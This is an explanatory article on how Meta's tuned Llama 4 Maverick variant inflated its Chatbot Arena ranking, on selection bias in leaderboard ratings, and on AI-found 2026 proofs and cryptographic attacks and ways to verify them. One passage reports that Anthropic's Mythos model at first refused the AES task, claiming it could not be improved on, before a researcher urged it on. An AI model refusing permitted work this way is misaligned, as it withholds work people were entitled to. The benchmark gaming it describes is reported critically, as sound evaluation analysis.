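Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by asking visitors which of two answers they prefer. Researchers from Berkeley and several other universities launched it in 2023. It was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. In April 2025, Meta announced a very high rating there for a version of its new model, Llama 4 Maverick. As with OpenAI's o3, the version that earned the score was not the one released to the public. A study published the same month found that Meta had also tested many other unreleased versions on the site.

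### How votes become ratings

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for one of the answers or declares a tie. If an answer reveals which model wrote it, the vote doesn't count.

Ranking models by their share of wins would be unfair to those that happened to meet strong opponents. The Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model *i* a strength βᵢ and sets the chance that *i* beats *j* at

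P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

A program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Multiplying these strengths by 400/ln 10, or about 174, and adding a constant puts them on the Elo scale. For example, if model A wins 64% of its votes against B, and B wins 64% against C, then A rates 100 points above B and 200 above C. A should therefore win about 76% of votes against C, even if no one has compared the two directly.

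*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) sets out some assumptions that this inference depends on. Chains of votes must connect all the models, and visitors must keep asking similar kinds of questions. The ratings must also come from an unbiased sample of results, and the sample is biased if developers can discard results they dislike.

Even a perfectly measured rating shows only what Arena visitors prefer, and they are not typical users. Singh and colleagues note that many are software developers who like puzzles and mathematics problems. In one released set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions are about *Star Trek* and none mention Chaucer.

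### The version that ranked second

Meta released Llama 4 on April 5, 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reported an Arena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. A few lines later, it invited readers to download Maverick without mentioning that the download was a different model. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, the experimental version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and many users assumed it was the released version.

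The Interconnects newsletter article *Llama 4* reported that many people soon found the Arena's Maverick behaved very differently from the one on other services, even with the instructions Meta recommended. In *Meta Fudging Facts Again. This time about AI*, the technology writer Om Malik (2025) pointed out that Meta had optimised the tested version for "conversationality".

The Arena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, including the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the answers as longer and more heavily formatted than usual, with frequent emoticons. When the Arena's style control setting adjusted the ratings for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second to fifth. Presentation therefore explains some of its success, though style control can't adjust for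 everything that makes an answer charming.

The Arena also tested the version that people could download, which ranked 32nd on April 12. The drop probably makes the released model look worse than it was, because many models on the list had nearly equal ratings. As The Decoder noted, the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places the released model 15th of 101 models at its release on an index that combines many benchmarks. The two lists cover different models, but the index suggests that Maverick did better on standard tests than in Arena votes.

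The Arena partly blamed Meta. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), it said that Meta had not interpreted the Arena's policy as it expected developers to, and should have stated more clearly that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. The Arena promised to update its rules.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, attributed the mixed reports about Llama 4 to services that were still adjusting their software to run it. He also denied a rumour that Meta had trained the models on test questions. Neither answer explains why Meta advertised the rating of a model that nobody could download.

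### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

*The Leaderboard Illusion* discloses that many of its researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the Arena. It says the study began when one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles. When the researchers asked the Arena's organisers about this in November 2024, they learned that some developers were privately testing several variants of a model at once.

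The study covers about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. Because the Arena's published data left out private variants, Singh and colleagues also collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025, asking the anonymous models in each battle who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta and ten to Google, and found another 16 from Meta on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Models sometimes give the wrong maker, so these counts are approximate, but the Arena did not dispute them in its reply.

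The abstract of the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* adds that one developer tested 27 private variants before one model appeared publicly in second place. Singh and colleagues did not have the private variants' scores, so they couldn't tell whether Meta had chosen the experimental Maverick for its high rating, or how far it was ahead of the other 26.

Testing many variants also lets developers collect more of the prompts that visitors send. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, together received 29.7%. When Cohere increased its number of variants from one to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

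The Arena also showed some models much more often than others. A model from Google or OpenAI could appear in as many as 34% of a day's battles, while a model from the startup Reka never appeared in more than 3.3%. The site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired. Open models were somewhat more likely to disappear than proprietary ones. Retirement can distort a rating because the questions change over time. Prompts in Russian grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, and a retired model that was good at Russian could not benefit from the increase.

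To find out whether Arena data helps a developer, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model on different mixtures of data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. The copy trained on no Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons with one of Meta's small models, the copy with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. The two copies trained on Arena data did slightly worse than the other on MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark, so the training had taught them to give answers the judge preferred without making them more knowledgeable.

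### The arithmetic of choosing the best of 27

A developer that tests many variants and publishes the best rating will usually overstate that variant's strength. Suppose 27 variants all have a true rating of 1,300, and the Arena measures each with a standard error of 10 points. (That takes about 1,200 votes per variant against equally strong opponents, with no ties.) Some measured ratings will be too high and others too low, and the developer publishes the highest.

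Let *F*(*x*) be the chance that one measured rating falls below *x*. The chance that all *N* of them do is *F*(*x*)ᴺ. Singh and colleagues use this to show that the highest rating exceeds the true one, on average, by

expected excess = ∫ ( F(x) − F(x)ᴺ ) dx

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the excess is the standard error multiplied by a number that depends only on *N*.

| Variants tested | Expected excess, in standard errors | Expected excess if the standard error is 10 points |
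|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

The developer of the 27 equally strong variants can therefore publish, on average, a rating of 1,320 for a model whose true rating is 1,300. The usual 95% interval would miss the true rating about half the time, because the probability that the highest of the 27 ratings is more than 1.96 standard errors too high is 1 − 0.975²⁷, or about 50%.

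A fresh test of the chosen variant removes the bias. The developer picked that variant because it was lucky in the first round of votes, and that luck has no effect on the second round. The new rating is as likely to be too low as too high, so it averages 1,300. But the tester has to discard the old votes, because combining them with an equal number of new ones leaves about half the excess. With three times as many new votes, about a quarter remains.

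The calculation changes if some variants are better than others. Suppose their true ratings also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation τ, and each measurement has standard error σ. The highest of 27 measured ratings will be about 2.00 × √(τ² + σ²) points above the variants' true average. On average, a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that lead is real and the rest is luck. With σ at 10 points, the results are as follows.

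| Spread of true ratings (τ) | Lead of the highest measured rating over the average | Part that is real | Part that is luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 30 | 63 | 57 | 6 |

When the variants differ more, the developer gains more by choosing the highest-scoring one, and a smaller share of that gain comes from luck. Testing the chosen variant again with new votes removes only the share that comes from luck. The rest is a legitimate result if the developer releases that variant, though it may reflect only a style that Arena visitors like.

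Even a real gain can make a ranking misleading. Singh and colleagues simulated two families of models, one slightly weaker on average. The weaker family ranked higher when its developer could choose the best of several variants and the other developer submitted only one. A reader would wrongly conclude that the weaker family's developer was generally better at making models.

### What the Arena disputed

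LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected mainly to the claim that private testing could raise a rating by 100 points or more. That figure came from a simulation, and LMArena pointed out that it depends on how widely Singh and colleagues chose to spread the ratings. LMArena calculated that a developer that ran 50 tests with 3,000 votes would gain about 11 points, and that the gain would shrink towards zero as new votes came in.

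Luck alone would produce about the excess that the Arena reports, which is 11 points from 50 variants. According to the first table above, that excess implies a standard error of about 5 points. With 3,000 votes, the standard error should be 5 or 6 points, depending on how many votes are ties.

Singh and colleagues' numbers are harder to defend. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in a summary, but about 50 points from twenty in the main text. The same simulation can't have produced both, because testing more variants can't reduce the expected maximum. The lower figure is possible only if the measured ratings have a standard deviation of about 27 points. Voting noise is much smaller than that, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences between the variants. The Arena doesn't regard such a gain as a problem. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it called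 it "a positive thing" if testing helps developers match people's preferences.

The two sides also disagreed about a live experiment. Singh and colleagues had submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the Arena, and the copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069. LMArena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlapped. The 17-point gap is close to its standard error of about 15, so it is ordinary noise. But four other models ranked between the two copies, so a developer that published only the higher rating would have gained four places through luck. In a second trial, two different versions of a larger model received ratings of 1,059 and 1,097. That 38-point gap is more than twice its standard error and is probably at least partly real.

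One of the disagreements is mostly about which models count as open. LMArena objected to a claim that open-source models had only 8.8% of the data, and gave the share of open models as 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' figure, 8.9% in their paper, covers only fully open-source models. Adding their 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

It is still unclear how much Arena data helps a developer climb the leaderboard. LMArena correctly objected that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge, so doubling a win rate there doesn't show what would happen with human voters. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the Arena's rankings. That means the two tests rank models in much the same order, but training on Arena prompts could still help more on one than on the other. Entering the three trained copies in the live Arena would have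 been a better test.

The dispute about fair access is also unresolved. LMArena said that every developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, under a policy it had published in March 2024. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or Elon Musk's xAI. Singh and colleagues counted four unreleased Cohere models on the main leaderboard, and wrote that Cohere had submitted them for the study and had never tested privately before. They found no private variants from academic labs. They suspect that academics did not know they could ask, but academics may instead have had fewer models to test.

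### What people at Meta said later

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, discussed the ranking in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Mark Zuckerberg*. By then the released Maverick was in 35th place. Zuckerberg said it had been "relatively easy" for Meta's team to tune a version that could be "way at the top", and that the released version had no such tuning. If so, the fall from second place was due mainly to deliberate tuning and less to luck in choosing among the 27 variants. He presented this as evidence that benchmarks are easy to game and said that Meta would judge its models mainly by how useful people found them in its products.

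Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as adding that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". LeCun also said that Zuckerberg had been very upset and had lost confidence in everyone involved.

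LeCun's account suggests that the problem went beyond the Arena, though the quoted remarks don't identify the other benchmarks. If Meta used a different model for each test, no single model produced all the scores, even if each score was accurate. Al-Dahle's denial could still be true, because a developer can choose a different model for each benchmark without training any of them on the test questions.

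Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, later said in an interview that Llama 4 disappointed because Meta had put all its promising research into Llama 3 and had no new approaches ready for the next generation (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Meta's Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*). That left Meta behind its rivals on reasoning models and other techniques.

### The Arena's rules in 2026

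The Arena first tightened its rules in May 2025. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the Arena would mark its score "provisional" until the released model had collected 2,000 fresh votes (LMArena, 2025). The label did not apply to developers that tested ten or fewer, although the highest-scoring of ten equally strong variants is still expected to rate 15 points too high when the standard error is 10.

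The rules dated April 30, 2026, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) close that gap. If a developer tested a model anonymously before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has "enough" new votes, however many variants the developer tested. The rules don't specify how many votes are enough or whether Arena discards the earlier ones. If Arena keeps them, the score will still be partly inflated after the preliminary label is removed.

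Other rules address the problem that Maverick exposed. A developer can still publish a score before a model's general release, but it must release the model within two weeks and confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If the versions turn out to differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a newer version of the policy, keeps these requirements and adds that the model must be available worldwide. Meta still takes part, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records the addition of its model Muse Spark 1.3 Max.

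Developers may still privately test as many variants as the site has capacity for, and may withdraw one before its rating has settled. The Arena gives the results only to the developer. Singh and colleagues had proposed a fixed limit, such as three variants at a time, and permanent publication of every variant's score. The Arena has adopted neither proposal, so the leaderboard doesn't show whether a new model was the only variant its developer tested or the best of many.

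## Proofs and code-breaking results announced in 2026

Discoveries can be easier to check than match results or benchmark scores, because outsiders can verify a proof from its text alone and test a code-breaking program by running it.

Some of the proofs and code-breaking results that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 were much easier to check than others. In July, Anthropic published two attacks on cryptography, the mathematical methods that keep data private and show who sent it. Anyone can run one of these attacks on a small test case, but the other would take far too much computation to try. In September, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof about the equations of fluid flow. In December, the two companies announced that they had found weaknesses in cryptography that people use every day, but they kept the details secret.

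### A proof that anyone can check

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could determine whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed within a finite time. Mathematicians call this a blowup, and the question is one of the institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems. No real fluid can reach infinite speed, so a blowup would show where the equations stop describing real fluids.

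On September 8, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an answer to the problem, a blowup found by an internal model. A smooth outside force pushes a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward, growing thinner and faster while its total energy stays finite.

OpenAI told reporters about its Navier-Stokes result before anyone outside the company had seen the proof, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. It then released a written version and a version in Lean, a proof-checking language. A small program called the kernel checks that every step in a Lean file follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier steps, and rejects the file if any step does not. Anyone can download the file and repeat the check without access to OpenAI's model. Taylor (2026) writes in *AI Systems Are Getting More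 Powerful* that checking ten earlier OpenAI proofs takes only minutes.

A claim to have a Lean proof is worth little without the proof file. In January, Freeman (2026) asked other Lean users about someone who claimed to have a Lean proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations never blow up (*Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*). Another user, Eric Wieser, pointed out that the promised file hadn't appeared. Proofs others published later that year show that solutions can blow up.

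### Why an expert still has to read the theorem

Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement written in the file, but it can't check whether that statement is the one mathematicians care about. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes this check as the crucial part of verification that people must still do.

The mistakes can be subtle. To save programmers trouble, Lean's main mathematical library assigns every function a derivative at every point, using 0 where none exists. Suppose someone writes the condition "the derivative of *f* is 0 everywhere" and forgets to require that *f* have a derivative. A constant function meets this condition, as intended, but so does a function so jagged that it has no derivative anywhere. A theorem about fluids involves many derivatives, so such a slip could admit a "solution" that isn't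 one, and the kernel would still accept the proof. Contradictory assumptions are just as bad, because they make any statement provable. An expert therefore has to read the definitions and the final statement, but not the proof, which is usually far longer.

The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, and a proof of any one of them solves it. Versions A and B state that the flow always stays smooth when there is no outside force, while C and D state that it can break down under some smooth force. OpenAI's model proved C and D. Although the official problem allows a force, The Next Web treated the force as a reason to doubt that the result qualified, and took OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize as a sign that the company had doubts too. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description, told Quanta Magazine he was "thrilled that the problem was solved".

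The force does make the result less striking, and Scientific American calls it an "often-overlooked" part of the problem. In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved, with heavy use of AI, that blowup can happen with no force at all. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks this proof and two others from the same month by how well people have "digested" them. The Navier–Stokes proof has a clear general strategy but still needs a proper write-up. Alpöge also used an internal AI model to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to prime numbers. A computer can check that proof, but it is enormous and exists only in Lean, so mathematicians are still working out its strategy.

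### How OpenAI's model found the proof

The theorem doesn't show how much of the work the model did by itself. Outsiders have only OpenAI's account of that. OpenAI says it began on September 1, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. Its staff assigned groups of agents, which are copies of the model that work on their own and use tools, to all the open Millennium Prize Problems. Separate groups worked on the versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that would prove smoothness and the versions that would disprove it.

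Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem in about 50 hours, finding a blowup in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

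An outsider can check whether these numbers are consistent. OpenAI reports that the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem. That is about 41 tokens a second for each of 10,000 agents over 88 hours, a normal speed for a large model. The account is therefore plausible, but this check doesn't confirm it, because an inaccurate account could be equally consistent.

The proof would be just as valid if a person had supplied the main idea. Readers would need the prompts and the agents' 2.7 million messages on the problem to judge how capable the model is, but the announcement doesn't include them. OpenAI disclosed that its staff guided the agents and that it had tried the other Millennium problems, so readers know Navier–Stokes was the success among several attempts. The cost is also uncertain. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing had cost several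 million dollars, while Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that a customer would have paid $15 million. Both could be right, since OpenAI charges customers more than its own costs.

### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster, of New York University, and Alpöge, of Anthropic, had been collaborating privately for most of a year. By August 22, they had a Lean-checked proof that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. They published it on September 7, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. The two had used models from several companies, and Buckmaster had put drafts of the work into Codex.

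The method made Buckmaster suspicious. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had spent years producing blowups with an outside force, and Buckmaster knew of almost nobody else using that method. According to Live Science, he asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on his Codex sessions and got no answer. He says he isn't accusing anyone, but he has called for an independent investigation. Bubeck has called Buckmaster's allegations about their conversations "false and inflammatory".

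The similar method is weak evidence that OpenAI used the pair's drafts. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on the ideas of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, two researchers in Madrid. The two had published their work, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so an agent could have read their papers and used the same method without seeing anything by Buckmaster.

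An influence through training data is harder to rule out. OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. The company says it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had improved its models, though it thinks this unlikely. KDnuggets, in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026), reports a firmer denial, that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the model. Both statements can be true because the collaboration had lasted much longer than two months. The pair's main advance came on August 15, so if the firmer denial is accurate, the model can't have learned the Euler proof from Buckmaster's prompts, but it might have learned from earlier drafts. The Next Web notes that computer checking can't settle this, because nobody outside OpenAI can inspect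 the training.

Nobody disputes that the rumour itself had an effect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been curious whether its model "could do it too". The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Live Science, fears that researchers will stop sharing promising ideas if a rumour can set off an effort on this scale.

### An attack that anyone can run

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview took about 60 hours to find a much faster way to break HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Digital signatures show that a message or website is genuine. HAWK's designers built it to resist quantum computers, which could one day break most of the signature schemes in use, and submitted it to NIST as a possible standard. Experts had reviewed it for two years before the model found the faster attack.

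Cryptographers measure attacks by the number of computing steps they need, usually written as a power of two. HAWK's designers provided a deliberately weak version, HAWK-256, for people to try attacking. The best earlier estimate for breaking it was 2⁶⁴ steps. The new attack needs about 2³⁸, roughly 67 million times fewer.

Anthropic published code that breaks HAWK-256 in a few hours. A sceptic can test the code by creating a new key pair, giving the program only the public key, and checking whether it recovers the private key.

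This test doesn't cover the full-strength versions of HAWK, which the attack is still too slow to break. Anthropic says the attack also roughly halves the key strength of these versions, so the designers would have to double the key size and lose much of what made HAWK attractive. That conclusion depends on a mathematical argument about how much more computation the attack needs as keys get larger. Experts have to check that argument, because the success against HAWK-256 supports it but doesn't prove it.

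Anthropic is again the only source for how the discovery was made. It says that the work cost about $100,000 in computing and that the model worked mostly on its own, with occasional guidance from a researcher who knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

### An attack that nobody can run

The second attack is on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which encrypts much of the world's data. AES-128, the variant Mythos attacked, scrambles a message in ten rounds. Cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds to estimate the full cipher's safety margin. Mythos made the best attack of its type on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster.

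The improved attack is still impractical. It requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice with the same key, which would take more than a million years at a billion billion messages a second. Nobody can time the old and new attacks against each other, so the speed-up was calculated, not measured. Anthropic gives a range because the size of the speed-up depends on how one measures running time. Researchers can test parts of the attack on a computer, but a mistake in the overall calculation could go unnoticed.

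In July, Anthropic described two more attacks that it planned to publish after further study. They show how much easier an attack is to verify when it can be run.

| Target | Best earlier attack | Attack found by Mythos | Could outsiders run it in July? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ steps | About 2³⁸ steps | Yes |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages | 200 to 800 times faster | No, far too costly |
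| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages and 2⁸⁶ steps | Under 2³⁰ messages and under an hour on a desktop computer | No, details not yet public |
| Serpent-128, 6 of 32 rounds | Over 2⁷⁰ pairs of messages and 2⁹⁰ decryptions | Practical, according to Anthropic | No, details not yet public |

LEA is a cipher for small, low-power devices, and Serpent is an older cipher. Anthropic's researchers had found the LEA attack recently and didn't yet fully understand it, but they were much more confident in it than in the AES attack because they could choose a random key and watch the program recover it.

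Anthropic released more about how Mythos found the AES attack than OpenAI did about its proof. Anthropic published the researcher's prompts, including the typing errors, and the model's reasoning from the session that produced the main idea. Mythos had at first refused to try, saying that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. Over the three days before it found the main idea, the researcher sent three substantive messages, which urged it to aim higher but contained no cryptography. This record is useful, but it has the same limit as the ten AlphaZero games that DeepMind published in 2017. Anthropic picked a successful session from a project in which the model wrote a billion tokens, so the record doesn't show how often the model failed.

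### Checking as the bottleneck

Mythos took about a week to find the AES attack. Two Anthropic researchers, who were not cryptographers, then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Anthropic predicts that human checking will become the bottleneck in academic cryptography, as it already has for software bugs, which models now find faster than people can confirm and fix.

Models also produce plausible arguments that turn out to be wrong, and an expert can spend as long rejecting one as confirming a good one. Models may therefore increase the demand for expert time even while they speed up research. Checking a result takes little expert time only if a machine can do most of it, as with the HAWK code and the Lean proofs. This is seldom possible outside mathematics. Taylor, who heads the company Axiomatic AI and earlier helped set up the US government's AI safety work at NIST,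 argues that engineering, biotechnology and defence are lagging.

Even when a computer has checked a proof, experts may have to decide what the theorem means in practice. On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the approach behind the main US standards for resisting quantum computers, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Three support the security of some lattice systems, and the fourth describes an attack that uses a quantum algorithm to solve certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. The proofs are machine-checked in Lean, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026).

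The number of steps in a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size *n*, but far more slowly than 2ⁿ. One example, though not the formula in Anthropic's paper, is n^(log₂ n). When *n* is 1,024, this is 1,024¹⁰, or 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which is far too many to carry out. The theorem can therefore be correct while the keys in use remain safe. Someone has to work out how much computation the attack would need at real key sizes, and whether the problems it solves are the ones the standards depend on.

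The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue adopting the new standards. NIST announced on December 3 that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. A review like this is less certain than a computer check because it depends on judgement, but it is much better than the developer's word alone. The papers are public, so other cryptographers can challenge the panel's conclusions.

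### The December statement

On December 2, the US National Security Agency told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The NSA (2026) explained in its press release that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but it did not name the companies or the algorithms. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA and two other US agencies also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

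Outside experts could only guess at the reason. Eamonn Postlethwaite of King's College London suggested three possibilities in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*. Someone might have found a new way to break one of the mathematical problems behind today's cryptography, a more efficient way for a quantum computer to break one, or a better way to correct a quantum computer's errors. No public information made any of these more likely than the others.

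Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves in a joint statement on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026). They said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. Their account makes the explanation about error correction unlikely, but it fits either of the other two. The companies did not name any algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

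British officials also confirmed part of the story. According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. The table separates what governments have confirmed from what only the companies have said.

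| Claim | Who has stated it publicly |
|---|---|
| AI companies reported discoveries that affect some cryptography in use | US agencies and the companies |
| The discovery is new and valid | NCSC |
| There is no immediate threat to the public | NCSC and the companies; US agencies in similar words |
| The discovery is separate from the November lattice papers | NCSC and the companies |
| Researchers found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models | The companies |
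| Anthropic and OpenAI found them separately | The companies |
| The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards | The companies; the NSA's advice implies that it agrees |

The governments have therefore confirmed that the discovery is real, but not how much of the work AI did, which is the main point for a claim about the strength of the models. The British confirmation is also not fully independent. Whitehouse said that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and when asked who had made it, he referred questions to the NSA.

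The companies brought forward the switch of their own systems to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. This will take money and effort, so it is some evidence that they take the weaknesses seriously. The NCSC, however, kept its existing deadline of the end of 2030 for the most important systems. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (December 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, but outsiders can't check that claim either.

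### The case for silence and its critics

Developers have a good security reason to withhold a weakness they find in cryptography that people are using. A company can fix an ordinary software bug with an update, but replacing a cryptographic algorithm across the internet takes years. Owners may have to replace devices that have the algorithm built into their hardware. The NSA adds that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later.

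Even the name of the algorithm could help a hostile government decide where to set its own models to work. OpenAI started its Navier–Stokes effort because of a rumour, and its agents had a proof within a week. Mythos's two main attacks cost only about $100,000 each. Publishing the HAWK attack didn't carry this risk, because nobody had put HAWK into use. Anthropic shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June, a month before telling the public.

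Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that secrecy also does harm, because people panic without solid information, and a major upgrade carried out in a panic is expensive. Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak, and to have NIST, which sets civilian standards, speak for it publicly instead of the NSA. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported on December 3 that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. That accurately described the public record, but readers couldn't tell from it whether the danger was small or being kept secret.

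The secrecy may also extend to future research. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA has halted AI cryptography research at the labs and proposed rules for future work. Anthropic and OpenAI defend such research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing the research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

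### How to support a finding without revealing it

Cryptographers have several ways to support a claim while keeping the important part secret, so a developer can withhold details without asking people to take its claim on trust.

A developer can show that it has a new code-breaking attack, without revealing the method, by solving a public challenge. An independent group publishes a problem that should be impossible to solve without a new attack, and the developer publishes only the answer. A small example is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. The answer, 83 and 97, is quick to check and doesn't reveal how anyone found it. A real challenge would use numbers hundreds of digits long, and the group would have to show that nobody had kept the answer.

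A correct solution proves that the developer can solve a problem of that size. It doesn't prove that an AI found the method, and the developer might have used enormous computing power instead of a new idea. Attackers would also learn from the solution which algorithm has a weakness and roughly how serious it is. This approach works only for attacks that are practical to run, so nobody could have demonstrated the AES attack this way.

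A developer can also publish a hash of its findings. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters, and nobody can feasibly construct a second document that gives the same string. The developer writes up the finding, adds a long random number, and publishes the hash of both together. Years later, when the finding is safe to disclose, the developer releases the text and the number, and anyone can recompute the hash. A match proves that the developer had this exact text when it published the hash.

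Until the developer reveals the text, the hash is no evidence that the finding is correct or even exists. Almost nothing can be learned from it except a date by which the developer had written the text. The random number is essential if the text is short, because an attacker could otherwise hash the sentence "We have broken X" for every well-known algorithm X and see which one matched. A dishonest developer could also publish hashes of many different texts and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right, much as an AI company could submit 27 models to Chatbot Arena and publish the best score. Readers therefore need to know how many hashes the developer has published.

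A zero-knowledge proof goes further by showing that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose Ana wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours, without telling him which is which. Ben holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. Ana then says whether he swapped them, and they repeat the test 20 times. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. If she gets all 20 right, Ben is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

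Mathematical versions of this procedure can show that someone knows a secret key, or has a Lean proof of a given theorem, without revealing the key or the proof. A developer could in principle use one to show that it has a valid attack, even one that needs too much computation to run. However, someone would first have to define precisely what counts as an attack and how to count its steps, and experts would have to check that definition as carefully as they would a theorem statement in Lean. A large proof would also need a lot of computation. The main information revealed would be in the statement being proved, which normally names the algorithm. The developer could hide the name by proving only that it can break at least one algorithm on a list, but this would be less informative. The developer would also need a zero-knowledge method that doesn't rely on the cryptography it had just broken.

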